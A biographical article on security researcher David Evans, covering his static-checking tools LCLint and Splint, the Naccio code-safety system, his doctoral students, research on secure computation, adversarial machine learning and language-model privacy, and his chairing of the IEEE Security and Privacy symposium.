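# David Evans: from an MIT doctorate to security research at the University of Virginia

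## MIT and the first years at Virginia: checking programs against written rules

David Evans is a computer scientist who works on security and privacy. He is Olsen Bicentennial Professor of Engineering and Professor of Computer Science at the University of Virginia, where he has taught since fall 1999 and where he directs the Security Research Group, a group of students and visitors. Evans describes the group's present work as mainly about the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence and machine-learning systems, including their privacy, security and fairness. His early research had a plainer object: ordinary programs, many of them in the language C, and the harm that mistakes in them can do. (He is not David C. Evans, the computer-graphics pioneer at Utah.)

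The main dates of his career, several of them from Evans's *Short Bio*, are these:

- 1994: bachelor's (SB) and master's (SM) degrees at MIT
- Fall 1999: joins the University of Virginia
- February 2000: PhD at MIT, on a thesis dated 19 October 1999
- 2009 and 2010: program co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy
- 2012–13: online courses with the teaching company Udacity
- 2017: program co-chair of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security
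- Now: Olsen Bicentennial Professor of Engineering at Virginia

Computer scientists publish most of their research as conference papers rather than journal articles. Each conference has a program committee of researchers who review the submissions and choose which papers appear. The program co-chairs appoint and run that committee.

As an undergraduate, Evans was credited on *On The Run*, a 1991 film from Marc Raibert's robotics group, and he still lists the credit in his *Publications*. His own research began under John Guttag, a professor of computer science at MIT, who supervised both of his theses. The 1994 thesis counted for both his bachelor's and master's degrees. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Policy-Directed Code Safety* (2000), has 19 October 1999 beside his name and February 2000 for the degree, which is why a bibliographic database entry such as *David Evans* gives 2000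 for the PhD.

### LCLint: assumptions written into the code

Static checking tools look for errors in source code without running it. When a tool points to the line containing a bug, a programmer can usually fix it quickly. A bug found in testing takes longer to fix, because the tester knows only which input went wrong. In the early 1990s the standard static checker for C, lint, had no information about what a programmer intended, so it found only simple anomalies. Program verifiers did far more by comparing code with a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. But Evans (1994), in *Using Specifications to Check Source Code*, judged them too expensive for nearly all applications. He intended his own static checker, LCLint, to fall between the two. It would accept a partial specification and run only the checks it could finish in about the time a compiler takes.

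The project grew out of a 1993 MIT seminar on formal methods, which Guttag taught with Jeannette Wing. Evans later told the trade magazine Electronic Design (2008) that he was looking for a master's topic at the time. According to Splint's *Credits*, Guttag and Jim Horning, of Digital Equipment Corporation's research center, had the idea of checking C code against specifications, and Evans was the main designer and developer. Evans, Guttag, Horning and Yang Meng Tan wrote the first conference paper, *LCLint* (1994). Tan had written the program that reads LCL, the specification language in the tool's name.

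In this first version the specification sat in a file of its own. It might give, for each function, the things that the function was allowed to change, and LCLint would flag code that changed anything else. Few programmers wanted to write and maintain a second file, though. Evans therefore added annotations, short comments inside the C code that a compiler ignores and LCLint reads. Evans, in *Static Detection of Dynamic Memory Errors* (1996), extended them to the handling of memory, and a small function from that paper is enough to explain the method:

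```c
extern char *gname;

void setName (/*@null@*/ char *pname)
{
    gname = pname;
}
```

Both `gname` and `pname` are pointers, variables that hold the address of something in memory. A null pointer holds no valid address, and a program that tries to follow one will usually crash. The annotation `/*@null@*/` means that callers may pass a null pointer as `pname`. The variable `gname` has no annotation, and by default LCLint requires such a pointer not to be null when a function begins or ends. The assignment breaks that rule, so LCLint reports that `gname` may be null when the function returns and gives the line where this can happen.

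The programmer can fix this in three ways, each of which makes the assumption about null explicit in the code. If the programmer removes the annotation from `pname`, LCLint will warn about any caller that might pass null. If the programmer adds one to `gname` instead, LCLint will warn wherever the program dereferences `gname` without first testing it. The function can also test `pname` and make the assignment only when it is not null.

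LCLint checks one function at a time. It assumes the annotations on a function's inputs are true at the start, checks that the promised conditions hold at the end, and checks at every call that the caller meets the called function's conditions. Its running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program. Other annotations work the same way. For example, `only` marks a pointer as the sole reference to a block of memory that the program must release, so LCLint reports a leak if the program overwrites the pointer before doing so.

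Evans made LCLint fast by using some crude approximations. The tool assumes that any condition could be true or false and that every loop runs once or not at all. As a result, its checking is neither sound nor complete, meaning that it misses some real errors and warns about some correct code. Evans wrote that this would be unacceptable in a theorem prover, but that a checker based on likely cases can look for many more kinds of error.

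The main trial was on LCLint itself, a program of more than 100,000 lines written by at least three people who handled memory in different ways. It had never released its memory properly, and several people, including Evans, had tried to fix this and failed. The first run, without annotations, produced about a thousand messages. Evans cleared nearly all of them by adding annotations or making small corrections, and one annotation on a type could remove dozens. The work took him a few days, spread over several weeks. He had previously spent more than a week attempting it with tools that watch a program as it runs, without success. A complete check took less than four minutes.

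Evans suppressed messages in 75 places because he thought they were spurious, but one of them later proved to be about a real bug. Testing also uncovered errors that LCLint had missed, including a few involving pointer arithmetic, two releases of memory that should not have been released, and several leaks through global variables. The trial is good evidence that annotations can help repair a large, messy program. It is weaker evidence of how much effort this takes, because Evans had written the checker and knew the code. Someone new to both might need much longer than a few days.

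### Naccio: limits on a running program

LCLint is for programmers who have the source code and want it to be right. Evans's doctoral work produced Naccio, a system for people who run programs without having the source code or any reason to trust the author, such as someone who opens an email attachment. Naccio takes a finished program and a safety policy and produces a new version that behaves like the original but cannot break the policy. The name is short for *catenaccio*, the defensive style of soccer that Inter Milan made famous in the 1960s. Evans developed the approach with Andrew Twyman, an MIT master's student who built the Windows version. Evans and Guttag supervised Twyman jointly, according to Evans's *Research Students of David Evans*.

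The Java language already had protections against untrusted code, but they were coarse. Java ran a safety check when a program opened a file, but not when the program later wrote to it. A user could therefore forbid a program to write to a file or let it write without limit, but could not choose anything in between. Java ran its checks whether or not the policy in force needed them, so to avoid slowing programs down too much, its designers put checks only on slow and infrequent operations.

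Evans and Twyman, in *Flexible Policy-Directed Code Safety* (1999), use a policy with the name LimitWrite to show how Naccio gets around this. LimitWrite forbids a program to alter or delete any existing file, and lets it write at most one million bytes in total. Naccio enforces it as follows:

1. A general description of files lists what any program can do to them: open, read, delete, write *n* bytes. It has no details of Windows or Java in it.
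2. The policy attaches a few lines of checking code to some of these operations. For the byte limit, a counter starts at zero. Before each write the code adds *n* to the counter, and it raises a violation if the total is above 1,000,000.
3. A separate description of the platform gives the match between real system calls and the abstract operations. Experts write it once, and authors of ordinary policies never need to open it.
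4. Naccio combines the three and generates a new version of the system library, with checks only around the calls that this policy restricts.
5. Finally it redirects the program to the new library. When the program is about to break a rule, a dialog box appears and the user can stop it.

A hostile program might try to jump past the checks or reset the counter. To prevent this, Naccio relies on lower-level protections, which in the Java version are mainly Java's own verifier of compiled code.

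Step 4 produces the savings, which Evans and Twyman measured on the Java version. They wrote a Naccio policy that copied the restrictions a Java web browser places on untrusted programs, then ran the file archiver tar on 3,152 files totaling 10 megabytes. Enforcing the policy through Naccio made the run 84 percent slower than with no policy, while Java's own mechanism made it 153 percent slower. On a test that sent data over a network, Naccio added slightly more overhead than Java's mechanism because it had to create an extra object for each connection. A policy that restricted only network use added almost no overhead to tar, which doesn't use the network.

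Naccio often added less overhead than the alternative, but an 84 percent slowdown is still large, and three small benchmarks, one described in the paper as a toy, are weak evidence about large applications. The prototype was also slow to prepare programs, converting about 15 kilobytes of code per second. Evans and Twyman called this speed unacceptable for most real uses, but they expected a better implementation to remove nearly all of the delay.

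Naccio also could not express some policies. It could act only at the operations in its resource descriptions, and only on the information they supplied. The write operation supplied the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves, so no policy could forbid a program from writing particular data. Policies also could not control memory or processor use, since a program can consume both without making a system call. The Windows prototype ran only on machines with the DEC Alpha processor, and in 1999 it protected the checking data only in single-threaded programs.

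Precise policies proved useful against honest mistakes. Evans and Twyman wrote one for tar that let it overwrite only files whose names ended in ".tar". If a user forgets to name the archive and types `tar -cf *`, ordinary tar replaces the first file in the directory with an archive of the others. Under the policy, the user gets a warning instead.

No static checker could have stopped that command, because the fault was in what the user typed and not in tar's code. Enforcement during a run works with actual values, so it can apply a limit of one million bytes exactly. But it slows the program, and it stops a violation only just before it would happen, on the path the program takes. Static checking does not slow the program and covers paths that no test has tried, but it has to estimate values that are known only at run time, which leads to false alarms and missed errors.

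### Splint: looking for buffer overflows

At Virginia, Evans returned to static checking, this time to find flaws that attackers could exploit. David Larochelle, his first graduate student there, extended LCLint to look for buffer overflows, which accounted for about half of all security vulnerabilities at the time. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. C does not check that data fits into it, so an input that is too long overwrites whatever is next to it. If that includes the function's return address, an attacker can replace the address and make the computer run code of the attacker's choosing. The Internet worm of 1988 spread this way.

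Defenses that act while a program runs already existed. One of them, StackGuard, could slow a program by up to 40 percent. In *Statically Detecting Likely Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, Larochelle and Evans (2001) also objected that a program that detects an overflow while running can usually only stop, so an attacker who fails to take over a server still shuts it down. They preferred to find the flaw before anyone installs the program.

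The older annotations put a pointer into one of a few states, such as "may be null". Buffers need numbers. Larochelle and Evans introduced `maxSet`, the highest position in a buffer that a program may safely write, and `maxRead`, the highest that it may safely read. The C function `strcpy`, which copies one string into another buffer, then has the precondition

maxSet(destination) ≥ maxRead(source).

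An array of 1,024 characters has a `maxSet` of 1,023, because C counts from zero. If a program copies a string of unknown length from a configuration file into the array, LCLint cannot show that the condition holds and issues a warning. Larochelle and Evans annotated the standard C library in this way, so the tool could find some overflows in programs that had no annotations of their own.

A checker that treats each loop as running at most once cannot determine how large an index will get, so the extended tool handles loops differently. It recognizes a few common loop patterns, estimates how many times the loop runs, and checks the first and last iterations.

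The first test program was wu-ftpd, a popular file server of 17,000 lines, in a version with known flaws. LCLint checked it in just over a minute and gave 243 warnings. Larochelle and Evans added 22 annotations, corrected the faulty code, and ran the tool again, which left 143 warnings. They believed that none of the 143 was a real bug. The real bugs LCLint found included a known overflow that a remote user could exploit by creating a series of directories and moving through them. It also found new bugs, including one that was still in the current release. The developers acknowledged that bug but did not consider it a security problem, because the string came from a local file and not from a user.

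The same flaw shows why the annotations were useful. Larochelle and Evans first annotated the function as requiring a buffer of 1,024 bytes. LCLint then warned about a caller that supplied only 200, and they corrected both the annotation and the repair.

The second program was the name server in BIND, software that translates Internet names into addresses. LCLint checked its 47,000 lines in under three and a half minutes, but a person still had to judge the warnings, so Larochelle and Evans studied only three files, with slightly more than 3,000 lines. They found a known overflow introduced with a digital-signature feature meant to improve security, and a series of unguarded writes that were safe only under the default configuration. BIND's developers agreed to add a check.

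Larochelle and Evans acknowledged that 143 false alarms in 17,000 lines was more than they would like. They argued that a user can dismiss most of them quickly and that the tool did better on the riskiest library functions, automatically clearing 92 percent of 225 calls in wu-ftpd. They also admitted that it misses some vulnerabilities, though it is impossible to tell from this study how many. Both programs had known flaws when the work began, and Larochelle and Evans had developed the rules for loops on wu-ftpd. BIND is the fairer test of those rules, and checking it required only a few more rules.

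A rival tool by David Wagner and colleagues had found overflows in the mail program sendmail without annotations. Larochelle and Evans replied that people spend most of their time judging warnings, so a little extra time writing annotations hardly matters if the warnings improve. Their approach depends on whether programmers will write the annotations. From an informal look at users' emails, they estimated that about a quarter of LCLint's users did.

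LCLint was renamed Splint, for "Secure Programming Lint", to mark the turn to security, and Splint is still available with its source code. Evans told Electronic Design in 2008 that the original plan had been to lead programmers "surreptitiously" toward fuller formal methods. He said the plan had not worked, as very few users ever wrote a separate specification. The small annotations lasted, and by 2008 Microsoft required them in most of its important projects for its own checking tools. Most compilers by then made many of LCLint's first checks by default.

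## The Security Research Group: students, collaborators and main projects

David Larochelle, who built Splint's overflow checks, was an early member of the Security Research Group (SRG) and earned his master's degree at Virginia in 2002. The group lists Evans as its director "since Fall 1999", when he joined the faculty. It gives no separate founding date, so it may have formed around him as he took on students.

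The Security Research Group says in *Security and Privacy Research at the University of Virginia* that it aims to help people and organizations control how others use their data. It belongs to two research centers funded by the US National Science Foundation. The AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, works on protecting critical systems from sophisticated attacks. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML), led by the University of Wisconsin, studies the weaknesses of machine-learning systems and ways to reduce them.

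### Students

Thirteen students had completed doctorates with Evans by summer 2025. The last column gives a first or later job.

| Year | Graduate | Subject of thesis | Co-adviser | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Jinlin Yang | Inferring rules about the order of events in programs | – | Microsoft, later Snapchat |
| 2008 | Nathanael Paul | Detecting malware from inside the disk | – | Postdoc, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam; later Gemini |
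| 2009 | Karsten Nohl | Privacy for radio-frequency (RFID) chips | – | Chief scientist, Security Research Labs |
| 2012 | Yan Huang | Practical secure computation for two parties | – | Associate professor, Indiana University |
| 2015 | Yuchen Zhou | Security and privacy of integrated web applications | – | Palo Alto Networks, later Facebook |
| 2016 | Samee Zahur | Efficient, easier-to-program secure computation | – | Google |
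| 2019 | Weilin Xu | Robustness of machine-learning models | Yanjun Qi | Intel |
| 2022 | Xiao Zhang | Limits of robustness in machine learning | – | Faculty, CISPA Helmholtz Center |
| 2022 | Bargav Jayaraman | Inference attacks on machine learning | – | Meta AI Lab |
| 2023 | Fnu Suya | Limits of attacks that corrupt training data | Yuan Tian | Assistant professor, University of Tennessee |
| 2024 | Anshuman Suri | Inference privacy in machine learning | – | Postdoc, Northeastern University |
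| 2024 | Josephine Lamp | Trustworthy decision support for clinicians | Lu Feng | Dexcom |
| 2025 | Hannah Cyberey | Auditing the sensitivity of language models | Yangfeng Ji | Postdoc, University of Virginia |

The early theses range over programs, disks, chips and websites. Since 2019 nearly all have been about machine learning, and co-advisers have become common.

Dozens of undergraduates have also done research in the group, and eleven of them later completed doctorates elsewhere. Adrienne Porter Felt worked with Evans from 2006 to 2008 on privacy in social-network applications. She then earned a PhD at Berkeley under David Wagner, whose overflow checker had been a rival to Larochelle's. By 2015 she led the usable-security team for Google's Chrome browser. An article that the group reposted that year described Evans's offer of a research project as a turning point in her life. Jack Doerner,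 who graduated in 2015, worked with Evans on secure computation. He completed a PhD at Northeastern in 2022 and returned to Virginia as an assistant professor.

In June 2026, the group's two doctoral students were Elena (Minjun) Long, who studies privacy in online advertising, and Mingtian Tan, who works on language models and time-series data with Tom Hartvigsen as co-adviser. Two undergraduates, Alexander Chung and Nia Mucher, were working on security rules and on auditing AI image generators.

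### The secret cipher in a billion cards

Nohl studied the small radio chips inside contactless cards. The most widely used one with built-in cryptography was NXP's Mifare Classic. More than a billion had been sold, for door locks and transport tickets such as London's Oyster card. The chip's cipher had stayed secret for 14 years. Manufacturers generally believed that recovering a cipher from the hardware alone would cost too much for an ordinary attacker.

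*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) showed that the cryptography on an RFID chip could be reverse-engineered cheaply. Nohl worked with Starbug and Henryk Plötz of the Chaos Computer Club in Berlin. They photographed the chip's layers through an ordinary optical microscope and wrote software to recognize its several thousand logic gates, which were of only about 70 types. Then they traced the connections in the part that held the cryptography, which took a lot of manual work, including finding and correcting their own mistakes. They got the remaining details by observing a card and a reader communicating.

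The cipher was weak because its key had only 48 bits, a length specialists had considered insecure for years, and its random numbers were predictable. An attacker who had prepared large tables in advance could find a card's key in minutes and copy the card. The same tables would work on many cards, so even forging bus tickets might be profitable.

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe when the enemy knows its design. Nohl and colleagues concluded that the rule also applies to ciphers built into chips, and recommended using publicly reviewed ones. Chips with such ciphers cost at least twice as much as the Mifare Classic, which sold for about half a euro.

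Nohl and his partners announced their results at a Berlin hacker congress on December 28, 2007. The Dutch government, a customer, was the first to react. By late January it was reconsidering its plan to use the card in a national ticketing system, according to the University of Virginia Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). A Dutch team also studying the cipher drew the same lesson about secret designs, and Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* credits Nohl and Plötz's presentation with helping the team understand the cipher.

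Nohl later found flaws in mobile-phone encryption and SIM cards. He usually tells manufacturers months before he publishes and withholds key details, according to a 2013 university article reposted by the University of Virginia Security Research Group. When he demonstrated weaknesses in German payment terminals in 2015, the banks dismissed them as "theoretical".

### Computing on data that stays secret

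Secure computation lets two hospitals compare genetic records, or two banks look for fraud across their accounts, without showing each other the data. In the 1980s, Andrew Yao devised a general method for two parties, the garbled circuit, but most researchers thought it too slow to be of much use.

The method starts from a circuit of logic gates, and any computation on a fixed amount of data can be reduced to such a circuit. The smallest case is a single AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice has one secret input bit and Bob has the other.

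1. Alice picks two random keys for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Call them A0 and A1 for her input, B0 and B1 for Bob's, and C0 and C1 for the output.
2. For each combination of inputs, she encrypts the correct output key under the two input keys. This gives the four ciphertexts in the table below, which she shuffles and sends to Bob.
3. She also sends the key for her own bit. It is a random string, so Bob cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
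4. Bob gets the key for his bit by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which he receives exactly one of B0 and B1. Alice does not learn which one he took, and he learns nothing about the other.
5. Bob now has one key for each input, and they open only one of the four ciphertexts. Inside is an output key. Alice has told him which output key means 0 and which means 1, so he can read the result.

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Keys needed to open | Key inside |
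|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0 and B0 | C0 |
| 0 | 1 | A0 and B1 | C0 |
| 1 | 0 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| 1 | 1 | A1 and B1 | C1 |

If Alice's bit is 1 and Bob's is 0, Bob has A1 and B0, finds C0 and learns that the answer is 0. He would have learned the same if Alice's bit had been 0. In a larger circuit, the key he finds becomes an input key for the next gate. Alice tells Bob what the keys stand for only on the final wires, so he can complete the computation without learning any intermediate values.

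Earlier programs built the entire garbled circuit in memory before evaluating any of it, and ran out of memory on large problems. Huang and Evans, with Jonathan Katz of the University of Maryland and Lior Malka, removed this limit in *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits* (2011). In their system, Alice sends each gate as soon as she has made it and Bob discards it after use, so memory use stays nearly constant regardless of circuit size. They also made the circuits smaller by having each party compute alone whatever depends only on its own data, and by using only as many bits at each stage as the numbers need.

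One test computed edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another, which is useful for comparing DNA. For two 200-character strings, the new system took 18.4 seconds, 29 times faster than the best previous protocol. The largest run compared a 2,000-character string with a 10,000-character one. It used 1.29 billion gates that needed encryption and finished in under 223 minutes, processing more than 96,000 of these gates a second.

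Huang and colleagues reported their largest speedup, 4,176 times, for counting the positions at which two 900-bit strings differ, but nearly all of it came from the older protocol's 213 seconds of preparation. Excluding preparation, their protocol was about 16 times faster.

The system also assumed that both parties would follow the protocol, even if they later studied the messages for clues. If Alice cheats, she can build a circuit that computes something else, and Bob may not notice. To prevent this, one party usually makes many copies of the circuit and the other opens some to check them, which multiplies the work. In 2013 Huang, Katz and Evans had both parties make circuits and check each other's. This cut the number that each must make to a third for the same level of security, according to the University of Virginia Security Research Group.

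As processors improved, sending the garbled gates over the network became the slowest part. Cryptographers had already found a way to avoid sending ciphertexts for XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ. If the two keys on every wire differ by the same secret string, Bob can combine his two input keys directly to get the right output key. In the best method compatible with this trick, an AND gate still needed three ciphertexts. Another method needed only two, but it also required ciphertexts for XOR gates.

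Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, got both savings at once. Mike Rosulek was at Oregon State University. They started from the fact that an AND gate needs only one ciphertext if one of the parties already knows one of its inputs. They called this a half gate. Normally neither party knows the inputs, but an AND gate can be split in two with a random bit *r*:

a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b))

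Alice chooses *r*, so she knows an input to the first half. She arranges for Bob to learn *r* XOR *b*, which gives him an input to the second half and reveals nothing about *b*, because *r* is random. Each half takes one ciphertext and the XOR that joins them needs none, so the whole gate takes two.

For a circuit with a million AND gates and 128-bit (16-byte) ciphertexts, the old method sends 3 × 16 × 1,000,000 bytes, or 48 MB. Half gates send 32 MB, but Bob has to do two cryptographic operations per AND gate instead of one. In tests with 80-bit keys, Zahur and colleagues found that an edit-distance program sent one-third less data, as expected, and its running time fell from 17.8 to 13.2 seconds. A program for the encryption standard AES also sent one-third less data, but ran only 7 percent faster.

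They also proved that two ciphertexts was the minimum for any scheme built from the kinds of operations then in practical use. Rosulek and Lawrence Roy went below that minimum in *Three Halves Make a Whole?* (2021) by cutting the keys in half and working on the pieces separately, a technique the proof had not covered. Their AND gates take one and a half ciphertexts plus five bits, or about 24.6 MB for the same million gates.

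The fast hash function that Zahur and colleagues suggested for half gates, and that many programs adopted, gets weaker as the number of gates grows, so very large computations had less protection than their key length implied. Programs can avoid this weakness by using a different hash function. Acharya, Azari and colleagues, in *Securely Instantiating 'Half Gates' Garbling in the Standard Model*, still describe half gates as widely adopted and among the most efficient schemes available.

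### Attacks on machine learning

Weilin Xu's work on malware with Evans and Yanjun Qi led the group into machine learning. In a study presented in 2016, they attacked two research classifiers trained to recognize malicious PDF files. Their system made many altered versions of a malicious file and searched for one that still did its damage but that the classifier accepted as harmless. It succeeded against both classifiers for all 500 files they tried. Xu then found that two very simple kinds of change got 47 percent of the files past Gmail's detector. Evans, writing for the group, called Google's response "somewhat disappointing".

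Image classifiers have a similar weakness. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a model misidentify the object in a picture, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a way to detect these examples that takes little computation. Digital images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. They "squeezed" each image to remove some of this detail, for example by reducing the number of colors or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbors. Squeezing should hardly change the model's output for an ordinary image, so if the output changes a lot, the image is probably adversarial.

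Xu, Evans and Qi measured the change by adding up the differences between the probabilities that the model gives to each class before and after squeezing. The resulting score is between 0 and 2. Suppose a model gives a picture a 90 percent chance of being a cat and 10 percent a dog, and after squeezing 20 percent a cat and 80 percent a dog. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The best detector for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, flagged any picture that scored above about 1.14. It used several squeezers and took the highest score, because different squeezers worked against different attacks. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of the ordinary images used to choose the threshold.

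They tried up to eleven attacks on each of three image collections. Overall, the detector caught 98.2 percent of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 percent on the larger photographs of ImageNet. It did poorly against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21 percent of the examples made by the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack.

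The attackers in these tests did not know about the squeezing, which worked poorly against attackers who did. Two months after the first version of the paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported effective attacks on the individual squeezers and on the combined detector, and concluded that several weak defenses do not add up to a strong one against an attacker who adapts to them. Xu, Evans and Qi had argued that stronger attacks might make an image unrecognizable. But in March 2018, a month after Xu presented the work at a security conference in San Diego, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger versions of existing attacks could readily get past the detector with very little visible distortion. Feature squeezing is now mainly of historical interest.

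On May 24, 2018, Evans gave a keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop in San Francisco. In the abstract, posted by the University of Virginia Security Research Group, he proposed to argue that the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples were probably not the right ones, and to ask whether they were leading researchers astray. Most work on images, including feature squeezing, measured an attack by how much it changed the pixels. The PDF study gives good reason to share his doubt, because someone sending malware does not care how much of the file changes as long as it still does its damage and gets past the filter.

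### What a model reveals about its training data

The group's more recent work is largely about language models. Cyberey and Evans have studied how to detect and control censorship in the models' answers. Much of the rest concerns privacy, which Evans had already studied with Jayaraman in other kinds of machine learning.

One of the main questions is whether an outsider can tell from a model's behavior that a particular record was in its training data, which is known as membership inference. A simple attack checks how well the model predicts the record, on the theory that it will do better on text it has seen. The answer matters if the record is a medical note, or a book used without its author's permission. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan, Suri, Evans and colleagues found that such attacks barely beat chance.

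That result covers only the attacks they tried, and a better attack might succeed. In December 2024 Suri, Zhang and Evans published a paper on whether an attacker can learn more from a model's internal parameters than from its prediction errors. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues questioned the field more broadly in a 2025 review of membership inference on language models, listed in *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*. In the title, they describe the attacks as "rushing nowhere" and promise a way to fix them.

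Even if the average attack does little better than chance, a model may have memorized a few passages well enough to repeat them, and those passages could include someone's address or password. *Beyond Indistinguishability*, by Ruixuan Liu, Evans and Li Xiong, examines how to measure the risk of extraction, in which an outsider gets a model to reproduce its training data. The paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, deals with models that companies offer through an API, an interface that lets other programs send prompts and receive answers.

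## Running the program committees of two leading security conferences

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where that paper appeared, has met since 1980, and security researchers still call it "Oakland" after its old location. Evans was program co-chair of the 30th symposium in 2009, with Andrew Myers of Cornell University, and of the 31st in 2010, with Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. (An older biography on the website of USENIX, a computing association, numbers them 31st and 32nd, but the conference itself counted 2010 as its 31st meeting.)

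The committee accepted 26 of 253 submissions in 2009, about 10 percent, and 26 of 237 research papers in 2010, about 11 percent. The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, accepted 26 of 176 in 2009, about 15 percent. Freedom to Tinker's *Acceptance rates at security conferences* (2009) describes that rate as normal for the top security conferences.

### More reviews for the stronger papers

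Before 2009, about 40 committee members reviewed the submissions in a single round and then met in person. In *Program chairs' report*, Myers and Evans (2009) explained that the meeting had become too large for good discussion, and that three reviews per paper sometimes left gaps. They borrowed an arrangement from networking and operating systems conferences. They enlarged the committee to 50, including themselves, and divided it in half. The 25 "heavy" members reviewed about 23 papers each and went to the meeting. The 25 "light" members reviewed about 20 each and took part only in the electronic discussion beforehand.

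Those loads add up to about 1,075 reviews, an average of just over four per submission. The chairs held three rounds of reviewing and dropped the weakest papers along the way, so every paper that reached the meeting had at least five reviews, and some accepted papers had eight. Myers and Evans thought the process had worked well, though it needed constant attention.

Reviewers did not see the authors' names. Myers and Evans believed this gave unknown authors a full hearing and made the process look fairer. But they noted that the people best placed to bias a discussion often knew who had written the paper anyway. Anonymity also made it hard to catch authors who declared a false conflict of interest with a committee member, which someone might do to avoid a harsh reviewer.

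Evans and Vigna kept the rounds in 2010. The table shows how many papers were still under consideration at each stage in the two years. Its last column covers a new kind of submission, the Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) paper.

| Stage | 2009 | 2010, research papers | 2010, SoK papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 253 | 237 | 30 |
| Second round | about 180 | 170 | 24 |
| Third round | 68 | 96 | 22 |
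| Online discussion | – | 70 | 14 |
| Committee meeting | 64 | 62 | 10 |
| Accepted | 26 | 26 | 5 |

Ransford, Bandhakavi and Trindade (2010), three students who reported on the conference, give the same 2010 totals in *Review of the Security and Privacy Symposium*. They put the committee at 50 members, while the opening slides by Evans and Vigna (2010), *Program Introduction*, list 49 besides the two chairs. In *Program Chairs’ Report*, Evans and Vigna counted 825 reviews of research papers, about 3.5 per submission. The 26 accepted papers received 136 of those reviews, or 5.2 each, so the students' reported average of five reviewers per paper can only be right for accepted papers.

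The scores also show how much reviewers disagreed. Reviewers used a six-point scale from "hopeless" to "strong accept", with no neutral middle. Only three of the 825 reviews gave the top score, all to papers that the committee accepted. Of the 136 reviews of accepted papers, 43, nearly a third, had recommended rejection. Some of these papers might well have failed with only two or three reviews each. That is a good argument for giving the extra reviews to papers still in contention.

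### Papers about what the field already knows

An SoK paper organizes and evaluates existing research instead of reporting a new result. The idea goes back to a workshop on the science of security that Evans organized in Berkeley in November 2008, sponsored by the National Science Foundation and two US intelligence bodies. *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security* (Evans, 2008) summarizes the views of the workshop's 43 participants.

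The participants agreed strongly that security needed more science in what Evans called the "weak sense", which meant collecting separate results into general knowledge. Researchers had learned a great deal about particular flaws and systems but had made little effort to fit the results together. The participants were less sure whether security has universal laws that would allow precise predictions. They also saw limits to experiments, because it is very hard to model a creative attacker. Researchers rarely reproduced one another's experiments, partly because academics had little incentive to.

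In a talk two and a half years later, *A Research Agenda for Scientific Foundations of Security*, Evans (2011) said security was unlikely to become like physics because humans will always be a factor. He compared the field with alchemy, which had a clear goal, an established theory and methodical experiments, and which led to modern chemistry even though it was wrong.

Evans's website *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* traces SoK papers to discussions at the workshop, although the workshop report does not propose a new kind of paper. People had made similar complaints at the business meetings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In the symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, the organizers wrote that the field seemed to "lose memory" of past work and produced too many small advances that did not always improve general understanding. Some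 people blamed the leading conferences, which wanted novel research and so left nowhere prominent to publish work that pulled old results together.

The symposium had already published 12 pages of short surveys covering its first 20 meetings in 1999, according to *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* by Neumann, Bishop and colleagues. Under Evans and Vigna's format, by contrast, anyone could submit a paper on any topic in security, and the full committee would review it.

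The committee was to judge SoK papers by the same standards as research papers, except that it would look for value to the community rather than novelty. According to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Call For Papers*, authors could survey a major research area, test a long-held belief against strong evidence, or compare rival solutions to a problem under realistic conditions. SoK papers were due on November 24, 2009, six days after research papers. The organizers warned that they would reject, without review, any late research paper submitted as an SoK paper.

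The organizers expected to accept two to four SoK papers but guaranteed none, and said they would rather have an empty track than publish papers of doubtful value. They made extra room in the program so that SoK papers would not take places from research papers. Accepted SoK papers would be presented as talks and published in the proceedings like the others. The organizers hoped that hiring and promotion committees would give an SoK paper the same credit as a research paper, but could not promise it.

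The committee accepted five of the 30 submissions, one more than the expected maximum. The papers dealt with machine learning for detecting network intrusions, two techniques for analyzing programs, automated tools that test websites for flaws, ways to establish trust in an ordinary computer, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The CAPTCHA paper evaluated on a large scale how well people solve the puzzles, so submissions could evidently include new measurements.

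Vigna stayed on as co-chair in 2011, with Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, as CPS-VO's *2011 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* records, and they kept the format. Other conferences adopted it later:

| Conference | First year of SoK papers | SoK papers listed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 2010 | 12 |
| IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) | 2017 | 2 |
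| Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) | 2019 | 7 |
| IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) | 2023 | 4 |
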